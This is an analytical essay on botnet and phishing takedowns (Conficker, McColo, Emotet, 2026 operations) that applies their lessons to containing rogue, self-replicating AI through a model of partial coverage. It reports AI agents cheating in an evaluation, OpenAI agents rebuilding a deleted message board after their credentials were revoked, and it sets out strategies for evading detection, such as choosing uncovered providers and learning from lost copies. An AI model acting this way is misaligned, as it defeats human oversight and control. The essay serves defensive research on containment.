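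The two companies gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other. When one company found a fake page for a bank that had hired the other, the hired company often did not know about the page and did nothing. Tyler Moore told Harvard Magazine that these companies were unaware of more than a third of the pages imitating their own clients.

Richard Clayton reported in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* that phishing sites stayed up about five days longer if the company with the contract to remove them never learned of them, and two days longer on average if it learned late. Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk, counting only two companies' lists of sites. That figure came from a rough model of money at risk rather than money stolen. The site lifetimes are firmer evidence, although the sites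 a company misses may differ in other ways from those it finds.

Antivirus companies had shared samples of suspect code since the early 1990s, and Moore and Clayton wanted takedown companies to share their data too. Eric Olson, a vice president at the security company Cyveillance, objected that weaker firms would free-ride on data that stronger firms had paid to collect, and that the stronger firms would leave the business. The banks were in the best position to settle the matter, because they paid the companies and stood to gain most from sharing. Moore tried to persuade the companies directly but failed.

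The phishers benefited from this gap without having to move or redesign anything. The study measured how long each site lasted but not whether the same people then opened another, so it does not show whether faster removal would have reduced phishing or only moved it to new sites.

### McColo and the return of spam

A bulletproof host can ignore complaints, but it still needs other companies to carry its traffic. McColo was a hosting company whose customers included botnet operators. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), the botnets controlled from its servers sent more than 75% of the world's spam. In November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet received evidence of suspicious activity on its network and cut it off.

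Spamhaus, which tracks spam, saw delivery attempts fall by about 60%. Other reports ranged from 5% to 90%, and the lower figures probably came from organisations that counted only spam that had passed their first filters. McColo reconnected through another carrier, Telia, and its botnets began sending spam again, but Telia ended the connection within hours.

People reading email benefited less than the drop in delivery attempts suggests. Clayton studied the mail arriving at one internet provider, and Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports that some methods of stopping spam became less effective after the shutdown. The shutdown probably removed mostly spam that those methods would have caught anyway. The spam they missed then made up a larger share of the total, as resistant bacteria do after a drug kills the susceptible ones.

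Spam began to rise again within two weeks and returned to its old level after about four months. If it rose steadily from 40% of that level to 100%, the shutdown prevented about 30% of the spam that would have been sent in those four months, or roughly five weeks' worth.

Movement explains at least part of the recovery. The computers in one large botnet, Srizbi, were still infected, and their operators only needed new domain names from which to send orders. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the security company FireEye registered those names first for about two weeks but could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control. Redesign may also have contributed. eWeek reported that Google told its customers spammers seemed to be adopting new strategies to avoid another shutdown like McColo's, but that Google found their methods hard to determine.

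### Conficker and the registries

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Most estimates put the number of infected computers above five million.

Each day, the worm generated 250 random-looking domain names and checked each one for new instructions. Security researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate the names in advance and register them first. But they had to register all 250 every day, because the worm's author needed only one to send it instructions.

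That required the help of the registries. VeriSign, Neustar and Afilias managed the names ending in .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. A second version of the worm added three country or territory endings, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block the worm's .cn names. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its registration fees, removing some of the cost that had been too much for FireEye. By the time the researchers, registries and companies announced themselves as the Conficker Working Group on 12 February 2009, they had registered all the worm's names for the next ten days.

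Four days later, researchers identified a version that could receive updates without a domain name. A larger rewrite, Conficker C, followed within weeks. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them run by countries' own registries. Infected computers could also pass updates directly to one another (peer-to-peer).

The group had less than three weeks to reach all those registries. In a presentation that June, Ritchie (2009), of the Canadian registry, said there had been no established way to contact registries, no mechanism for blocking names, and no policies for doing so. The great majority of registries cooperated anyway, but a few replied that their countries' rules did not allow it.

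Keeping Conficker C's author out was close to a weakest-link problem, because a single registry that refused to block names could have let the author reach most of the infected computers. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, or 1%. Suppose that one of 110 registries, with about 450 of the day's names, refused to block them. If the author registered 100 of those names and each computer chose its 500 at random, 63% of the computers would reach at least one on the first day (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Repeating this for three days would raise the figure to 95%.

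In March the group failed to register two or three names (its review gives both numbers), which helped the new version reach nearly a million computers. On 1 April it blocked every name on the much longer list. A week later, the author installed a spam program and fake antivirus software through the peer-to-peer connections, so even complete cooperation from the registries could not have prevented it.

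The author redesigned the worm when the defence was working almost perfectly, so incomplete coverage did not cause the redesign, but it did help the new version spread.

The Rendon Group wrote the review for the US Department of Homeland Security after interviewing 15 members of the working group. The members thought their biggest success was keeping Conficker's author from taking control of the botnet, and their biggest failure was being unable to clean the infected computers, at least five million of which remained. But they were judging their own work, and Conficker's author may have lost interest or been scared off by the publicity. The review says the author did not seem to have tried very hard. Some country registries later stopped blocking domain names for Conficker C because of the cost and doubts about their legal authority.

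Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million computers still infected with the Conficker worm after six years, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet nobody controlled was not worth cleaning up. But some of the same machines were also infected with GameoverZeus, the software of a second botnet. The defenders had stopped the worm's author from controlling it, or at least outlasted the author, but they had not got rid of it.

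### Emotet's return

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its infrastructure, including several hundred servers worldwide, and redirected infected computers to servers run by the police (Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021)).

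Emotet stayed offline for nearly ten months, then came back on 14 November 2021 with help from TrickBot, another criminal network, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022). By early March 2022 it had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, or 8% of the 1.6 million it had infected before the takedown. That percentage understates the recovery, because the 1.6 million infections had built up over years and the 130,000 in less than four months. The number of control servers had recovered further. Black Lotus Labs counted about 200 since the return, compared with just over 300 in May 2019.

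The operators' new control servers were again mostly in the United States and Germany, both of which had taken part in the January takedown. The takedown had removed the existing servers but did not stop anyone from renting new ones in the same countries, so the operators did not need to find countries that had not taken part.

It is less clear whether Emotet's operators redesigned it to survive another takedown. The new version used different encryption and seemed to lack a feature that had turned some infected computers into relays for the operators' orders. Those relays had helped the botnet survive the loss of individual servers, so dropping them probably made it easier to disrupt. Black Lotus Labs thought the relays might return as the botnet grew. On this evidence, the operators had rebuilt Emotet without making it more resistant to takedowns.

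### The takedowns of 2026

In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, with help from about twenty companies. The botnets consisted of more than three million hijacked devices, mostly household equipment such as cameras and WiFi routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operators rented out the botnets for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working.

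The largest attacks did not become rarer straight away. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, blocked 805 attacks of more than one terabit per second between April and June, over six times as many as in the previous quarter (Cloudflare, 2026). It counted 251 in the next quarter and noted that the fall coincided with the takedown. But the takedown came just before the sharp rise, and 251 is still nearly twice the number for January to March. There may have been fewer attacks than there would have been without the takedown, but these figures do not show lasting suppression.

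New botnets were also appearing. Cutting off the control servers does not repair the devices, so another operator can hijack them through the same flaws. Fixing or exposing those flaws can slow the spread. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that KimWolf's growth slowed somewhat after the security firm Synthient disclosed in January how the botnet was spreading.

Police have had to return to some targets within months. StealC is a password-stealing program that its makers rent to other criminals. Authorities seized some of its servers in June 2026, then took down another 102 in November (Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Either the June operation had missed many servers or the criminals had replaced them, and we cannot tell which from the totals alone.

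Sality, which had operated since 2003, was a harder target because its infected machines passed orders directly to one another. *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike and law enforcement agencies disrupted it on 31 August. Each infected machine kept a list of others it could contact and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online, but it did not verify their identities. CrowdStrike used this weakness to remove the real contacts from the lists and add sinkholes, which are servers that collect the infected machines' messages without passing on orders.

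Peer-to-peer botnets can therefore be disrupted, but Sality lasted more than twenty years. Europol, which coordinates police work across Europe, had supported action against it since 2017. Sality had about a million machines at its peak, although CircleID cautions that this was not its size at the time of the operation. Three months is too short to tell whether the disruption will last.

### Traffic with false addresses

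Takedowns depend on someone noticing an attack and responding, but a network can prevent one kind of attack by checking its own outgoing traffic.

Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, but the sender can fill in a false one. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends requests to public servers and gives the victim's address as the sender's. The servers send their replies to the victim, and these replies can be much larger than the requests (SecurityBrief UK). If each reply is 50 times as large, one gigabit per second of requests sends 50 gigabits per second to the victim. The victim cannot tell from the replies who sent the requests.

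A network that uses source-address validation discards any packet from a customer whose source address the customer is not allowed to use. The network has to configure and maintain the filters, and a mistake can block legitimate traffic. Most of the benefit goes to potential victims on other networks, while the network itself remains exposed to attacks from every network that has not installed filters. Customer checks by cloud providers would similarly create work and risk for the provider while mostly benefiting others.

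Internet engineers have formally recommended this filtering since 2000. The Spoofer project measures its uptake with software that volunteers run on their own computers. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks it tested still let out packets with false addresses. Volunteers' networks are not a random sample, and uptake may have changed since then.

Even if three-quarters of networks filter their traffic, the protection may be much less than 75%. Attackers who cannot easily move lose the ability to use false addresses, but others can rent a server on a network that does not filter, and the uptake figure does not show how many have done so. Attackers can also switch to methods that don't need false addresses. For example, an operator with three million hijacked devices can flood a victim from the devices' real addresses, so universal filtering would end reflection attacks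 but not all denial-of-service attacks.

### Human operators and rogue AI

People made the changes in all these cases. Conficker's author followed the security researchers' work and wrote new code in response, and Emotet's operators rented new servers and found a partner to help them restart. Once Conficker's author stopped, the worm stopped changing, because the hundreds of thousands of copies that survived for years could not write new versions of themselves.

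A rogue AI might be able to do that redesign work itself. The Toronto worm devised its own attacks, but no defenders were trying to block it, so it did not have to replace a lost means of communication between its copies, as Conficker's author did within weeks. The botnet record includes effective redesigns but gives little evidence of how quickly or how well an AI would produce them.

Human operators also have weaknesses that a rogue AI may not share. Police can arrest them, and publicity may frighten them into giving up. Most want money, so a takedown can succeed by making a botnet unprofitable, even if they could still rebuild it.

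Most of these takedowns also worked by cutting infected computers off from the person giving orders. A computer with Conficker did little harm while it waited for instructions that never came. A copy of a rogue AI could carry on without instructions, so cutting its communications might isolate it without stopping it. However, a capable AI model could not run unnoticed on a cheap camera, as a botnet program can.

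## Whether gaps in coverage would make rogue AI harder to stop

A defence that covered most computers could let rogue AI survive on the ones it missed. Worse, the surviving AI might develop resistance, meaning it could also survive on computers the defence covered.

Some researchers expect gaps in coverage to make rogue AI harder to stop. In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about AI systems that can evolve. According to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that any imperfect attempt to control how AI systems reproduce will select most strongly for traits that help the systems escape control, much as antibiotics and pesticides select for resistance. They therefore want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction.

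For gaps in coverage to breed resistant AI, five things would have to be true:

1. Copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit.
2. Countermeasures remove some copies and spare others because of those differences.
3. Uncovered computers keep the population alive.
4. Whatever helps copies survive there, or where covered and uncovered computers meet, also helps them on covered computers.
5. The survivors spread again before defenders update the countermeasures.

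### What copies inherit

A model's weights do not mutate as genes do. A computer can check a copied file against the original, so a million copies of the same weights can be identical. If the copies were identical in every other way too, none would have an inherited advantage for selection to favor.

But an AI agent also works from instructions, notes and software tools, which it can change and pass on. In Anthropic's replication tests, notes from earlier copies helped later copies spread. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a ratchet in which self-modifying agents almost never give up tools, permissions or knowledge, and later generations combine them with others.

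That may be too strong, because agents with limited memory can lose things. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), Chassang had AI agents run 100 simulated farms for 100 rounds. Each agent followed a short written list of principles, which always began with a rule to give at least half of its output to humans. In every round, 40 farms changed hands. Farms that had invested more in expansion were more likely to win them, and each farm that changed hands inherited the winner's principles. By the last 20 rounds, the agents were giving humans only about 6% of their output.

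The simulation shows that written instructions can vary, pass to new agents and change how a population behaves. It does not show how much of the change came from selection, because the agents also revised their principles every round to raise productivity. They could keep only ten principles, so they dropped some older ones to make room for notes about which seeds grew best. A rogue AI could lose a method of evading detection in the same way if it went a long time without needing it.

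Methods can also pass between agents that are not copies of one another. Chassang notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack spread ideas through their message board, apparently without making full copies of themselves. One agent gave a newcomer its research on how to cheat, along with a mistaken belief about how the scoring worked, and the newcomer accepted both. Chassang compares this to the way bacteria share resistance genes, sometimes across species, through small rings of DNA called plasmids. A trick for getting past one provider's checks could likewise reach AI systems with quite different weights, even if the agent that discovered it never copied itself.

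### Selection or luck

A countermeasure selects for resistance only if inherited differences affect which copies survive. Suppose a provider investigates one in ten accounts at random and removes any rogue AI it finds. The remaining copies survive by chance, so their descendants will be just as easy to remove. If the provider instead investigates accounts that send unusual amounts of traffic, copies with instructions to send little will survive more often, and so will their descendants. Providers have good reason to look for suspicious behaviour instead of checking at random, so some selection seems likely.

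A broader dispute is whether AI systems undergo natural selection at all. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they will, and that selection will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Hendrycks thinks competition between AI companies already amounts to such selection.

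The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree. The abstract of their paper, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), compares AI with domesticated animals. People decide which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that whether a model is copied in future does not depend on how well it deceives anyone, so no feedback favours deception for the model's own benefit.

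This is a reasonable objection to Hendrycks's claim about commercial AI, but it does not apply to copies that have already escaped human control. Boudry calls such AI "feral", finds it plausible that some will eventually exist, and accepts that trying to eradicate it would select for copies better at evading control.

Boudry and three researchers, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, mainly disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution of AI is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three say that the self-replication seen in experiments is not yet a result of evolution but makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry argues that evolved drives would take very many generations of selection in the wild, which today's systems have not had. Resistance to one countermeasure could take much less time, because it might need only a small change to a copy's instructions. Both sides would ban the release of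 self-replicating agents.

### Shelter without resistance

Even if a rogue AI never became resistant, copies could survive on uncovered computers and keep reinfecting covered ones. The owner of a covered computer might mistake this for resistance, because the infection would keep coming back.

Fu, Nowak and Bonhoeffer (2015), in *Spatial Heterogeneity in Drug Concentrations Can Facilitate the Emergence of Resistance*, modelled the same problem in cancer. Cells kept spreading from parts of the body that the drug barely reached to parts where it would otherwise have killed them all. The poorly reached parts also made resistance more likely, because susceptible cells could multiply there and produce resistant mutants, some of which then moved to the treated parts. Resistance usually arose faster this way than when susceptible cells moved first and mutated under treatment. The main exception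 was when resistance slowed a cell's growth in the poorly reached parts more than the drug slowed the growth of susceptible cells elsewhere.

An uncovered provider does not work like a refuge on a Bt farm, because a rogue AI copies itself without mating. Ordinary copies at that provider cannot dilute the resistance of others. At most, they compete with resistant copies for computers.

Experiments on bacteria suggest that leaving gaps may help little. *The emergence, maintenance, and demise of diversity* describes one in which populations of bacteria grew for 20 days, or about 133 generations. Resistance evolved in every group exposed to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, including those that had drug-free periods or drug-free places. Drug-free periods did not stop resistant bacteria from taking over completely. Drug-free places slowed the takeover, and 6 of the 10 populations that had them still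 contained both resistant and susceptible bacteria at the end.

### A model of partial coverage

A simple model can show when rogue AI would need resistance to survive and when shelter would be enough. Suppose each copy makes *b* = 0.1 new copies a day, or one every ten days, and puts them on computers chosen at random. Countermeasures cover a share *c* of all computers. They remove copies from covered computers at a rate of *d* = 1 a day, so a copy there lasts one day on average. On an uncovered computer the removal rate is *e* = 0.02 a day, so a copy lasts 50 days. The average number of new copies that each copy makes in its lifetime is:

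*b* × [(1 − *c*)/*e* + *c*/*d*]

The population grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Now suppose some copies are harder to detect, so they last ten days on a covered computer instead of one (*d* = 0.1), and the copies they make inherit this trait.

| Coverage | New copies made by an ordinary copy | New copies made by a resistant copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.55 | 3.0 |
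| 80% | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Below about 82% coverage, even copies with no resistance can multiply. Resistant copies multiply faster and gradually take over, but the defence would have failed without them. Above 82%, non-resistant copies die out and only resistant ones can spread.

At 90% coverage, an established population of ordinary copies halves about every 77 days, while a resistant one doubles about every 35 days. The total could fall for months before rising again, so defenders might think they were winning. Feder and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an HIV patient who took a single drug, AZT. The amount of virus fell at first and took 16 weeks to return to detectable levels.

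Resistant copies also have to appear before the ordinary ones are gone. Suppose 1,000 ordinary copies are on randomly chosen computers, and one in a thousand new copies is resistant. Most resistant copies leave no lasting descendants because defenders happen to remove them early. At 90% coverage, only one in five founds a lasting population. Allowing for this, the chance that a resistant population takes hold is about 72% at 85% coverage, 25% at 90% and 6% at 95%. At 100%, resistant copies only just replace themselves, so their line eventually dies out by chance.

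The result is roughly bell-shaped, like the adherence curve for HIV drugs. Resistance brings no advantage without coverage, and full coverage eliminates the ordinary copies before they can make many new ones. Resistance is most likely to rescue an otherwise doomed population when coverage is just above 82%. Unlike a missed dose, which leaves a gap in time, an uncovered provider leaves a gap in space that may stay open for years.

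Full coverage is safe in this example only because resistant copies are still fairly easy to remove. If they lasted 20 days on a covered computer instead of ten, each would make two new copies even at 100% coverage. Similarly, resistant HIV can keep multiplying in patients who take every dose of a weak drug.

Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018) tested a close biological equivalent of the model in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*. They considered a virus that enters a population in which some hosts are immune. The original virus can no longer spread once the immune share reaches 1 − 1/*R*₀, the same formula as Barrett's target for vaccination. In their example *R*₀ was 2.5, so the threshold was 60%. The virus was usually most likely to survive by evolving when the immune share was near the threshold.

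Chabas and colleagues then put about 300 phages, viruses that infect bacteria, into each of many bacterial cultures. The immune share of the bacteria ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Phages that could infect the immune bacteria turned up most often when the immune share was intermediate, as the theory predicted. *Can breeders prevent pathogen adaptation when selecting for increased resistance* models a similar risk. As more hosts become immune, the original disease disappears, but a mutant that can infect immune hosts can invade more easily.

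### When copies choose where to go

So far the copies have landed on computers at random, like phages in a flask, but a rogue AI could choose where to copy itself. If coverage is 90% but half of new copies go to uncovered computers, an ordinary copy makes 2.55 new copies in its lifetime, the same as at 50% coverage with random placement. Even putting 18% of new copies on uncovered computers, instead of the 10% expected by chance, is enough to keep the population from shrinking. The copies would only have to notice where earlier copies had lasted longest, without understanding the countermeasures.

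Gaps in coverage make resistance less necessary. Chabas and colleagues found this effect when their virus tended to land on hosts it could already infect. The virus was more likely to survive, but evolution contributed less to its survival. Movement can also make gaps less protective. In Fu and colleagues' cancer model, untreated sites sped up resistance only if cells moved between sites below a certain rate. Faster movement hindered resistance, presumably because too many cells left the untreated sites and met the drug. A rogue AI that could tell covered computers from uncovered ones would avoid most of those losses.

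Defenders could partly tell whether rogue copies were surviving through shelter or resistance by looking at where the copies were. With random placement at 90% coverage, about 91% of the surviving ordinary copies in the model are on uncovered computers at any time, compared with 25% of resistant copies. Wider coverage would be the remedy if rogue copies lasted only at careless providers, but the countermeasure itself would need to change if they began to last longer at careful providers too.

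These numbers are illustrative. In the model, copies are independent, removal rates are fixed, resistance has no drawbacks for a copy, and there are always more computers to infect. In practice, the uncovered computers might fill up, which would stop growth there but not the attempts to spread. If they held 100,000 copies, those copies would still send out 10,000 new ones a day, each of which could be resistant.

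The results depend heavily on two of the rates. If each copy made 0.25 new copies a day instead of 0.1, defenders would need about 94% coverage, not 82%, to make ordinary copies die out. But if the "uncovered" providers removed copies at a rate of 0.1 a day, a tenth of the rate at covered providers, ordinary copies would decline at any level of coverage above zero. Modest checks at the worst providers could therefore achieve more than better checks at the best ones.

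### Learning at the edges

A copy gains nothing by hiding in the shelter, because nobody there is looking for it. If hiding slows copying, the copies that hide will become a smaller share of the population there. Suppose a resistant copy avoids notice by making new copies half as often. At 90% coverage it would make an average of only 0.7 new copies in its lifetime, so its line would die out too. Resistance can rescue the population at that coverage only if it slows copying by less than about 29%.

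Selection for evasion would therefore happen mostly where copies try to move from uncovered computers to covered ones. Unlike bacteria, a rogue AI might also learn there from the loss of other copies. It could see that a copy stopped responding two days after arriving at a certain provider, then try another method. Chassang compares weak safeguards to antibiotic doses too low to stop susceptible bacteria but high enough to favour resistant ones. An agent that repeatedly meets safeguards that fail to contain it can learn to get around them, so weak defences give it a "dangerous training signal". On this view, laboratories that test agents under weak security put everyone else at risk.

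A technique that an agent learns at one cloud provider may not work at another. Chabas and colleagues found that a virus was less likely to take hold when the immune hosts had several different kinds of immunity. When four kinds were equally common, one mutation let the virus infect only a quarter of the immune hosts. Cloud providers might gain similar protection by using different detection methods. They would still need to share what they found, which the companies that removed phishing sites did not do. An agent that could reason about each defence separately would be less hindered by this variety than a virus, which has to wait for mutations.

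### Planning instead of selection

Reasoning could let a rogue AI adapt without selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adjust after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, each individual's behaviour is fixed, and the better-adapted individuals leave more descendants. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

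Lo and Zhao prove that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals are rare at first. Learning removes that delay. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three kinds of evolution they compare, and Darwinian evolution is the slowest.

In the coverage model with 50% coverage, the ratio of resistant copies to ordinary ones doubles about every 32 days. If one copy in a million were resistant at first, selection would take about 21 months (20 doublings) to make resistant copies as common as ordinary ones. An agent that worked out the same method of resistance could spread it within a day by writing it in a file that the others read.

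OpenAI's agents have already shown some of this ability. Scientific American reports that after the company deleted their message board, revoked their credentials and rebuilt the system they had used, the agents re-created the board by another method and went back to working together. Selection, in which some agents die while better-adapted ones multiply, would be a poor explanation, because the agents found a way around the obstacle themselves. This is one case, and it happened inside a company's own systems.

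AI agents can plan, which weakens the comparison with medicine. Full treatment leaves few bacteria to mutate, but complete coverage would not stop a rogue agent from studying a defence before meeting it, for example by reading about it or practising against a copy. Chassang accepts this limit of the bacterial analogy and suggests another analogy, to insurgents, who plan ahead and hide in a larger population. Governments fighting insurgents depend on what that population is willing to report, so Chassang suggests training ordinary AI agents to recognise bad behaviour in other agents and tell humans about it.

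Gaps in coverage would still help an agent that plans, by giving it computers, time and a place from which to test its ideas against real defences. The testing could matter a great deal, because in Lo and Zhao's model an agent that judges its variants by the wrong standard keeps improving by that standard without reaching the behaviour that actually works best. Trying more variants only takes it to the wrong behaviour faster. Natural selection can correct the error, because it acts on what actually survives, but this may be slow. A rogue AI that did not know why its copies were disappearing might get very good at hiding its network traffic when its payments were giving it away. Providers that revealed little about how they caught a copy would make that mistake more likely.

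More computing power would not necessarily speed up the search in proportion. In the most favourable case Lo and Zhao consider, the gain from testing *n* variants grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*, so testing 1,000 variants instead of 10 only triples the gain. On harder problems the gain levels off.

### Rollout and updates

A gap matters more if defenders are slow to close it. Suppose coverage stays at 50% while the population grows from 1,000 copies to 10,000, which would take an established population of ordinary copies about ten weeks. If coverage then rises to 90%, the chance that a resistant population takes hold is about 94%, compared with 25% if coverage had risen at 1,000 copies. This is true even if none of the 10,000 copies is resistant yet.

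*The speed of vaccination rollout and the risk of pathogen adaptation* models a mutant that can infect vaccinated people. A mutant that appears early in a vaccination campaign will probably die out, because few people are vaccinated and it has little advantage over the original, but it is more likely to spread if it appears later. Faster vaccination therefore gives a mutant an advantage sooner, but it can also leave fewer infections in which one could arise. The coverage model has the same two effects, and above 82% coverage the smaller supply of new copies matters more.

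Defenders can also update a countermeasure after resistance appears. At 90% coverage, a resistant population grows about 1.8-fold in a month and 37-fold in six months. If providers learned to detect the resistant copies within a month, they would face a problem not much larger than the original one. A provider that did not install the update would in effect be uncovered.

Boudry expects the fight against rogue AI to become an arms race that neither side wins for good, as with computer viruses. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have adapted for decades and prevented a true catastrophe. Boudry also expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down feral AI. The only exception to this pattern would be an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which Boudry thinks very unlikely because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

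But people developed that malware at human speed, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find the possible speed of AI evolution alarming. Defenders would have AI too, but an update protects a computer only once someone installs it, and owners already take months or years to patch some systems.

Chassang suggests that defenders also keep some tools in reserve. Doctors save some antibiotics for infections that resist the usual ones, so that bacteria have less chance to adapt to them. Developers could similarly keep models for monitoring and intervention that were more capable than those in general use, so that rogue agents would have had no practice against them. The advantage would last only until a similarly capable model became widely available, for example because another developer published its weights.
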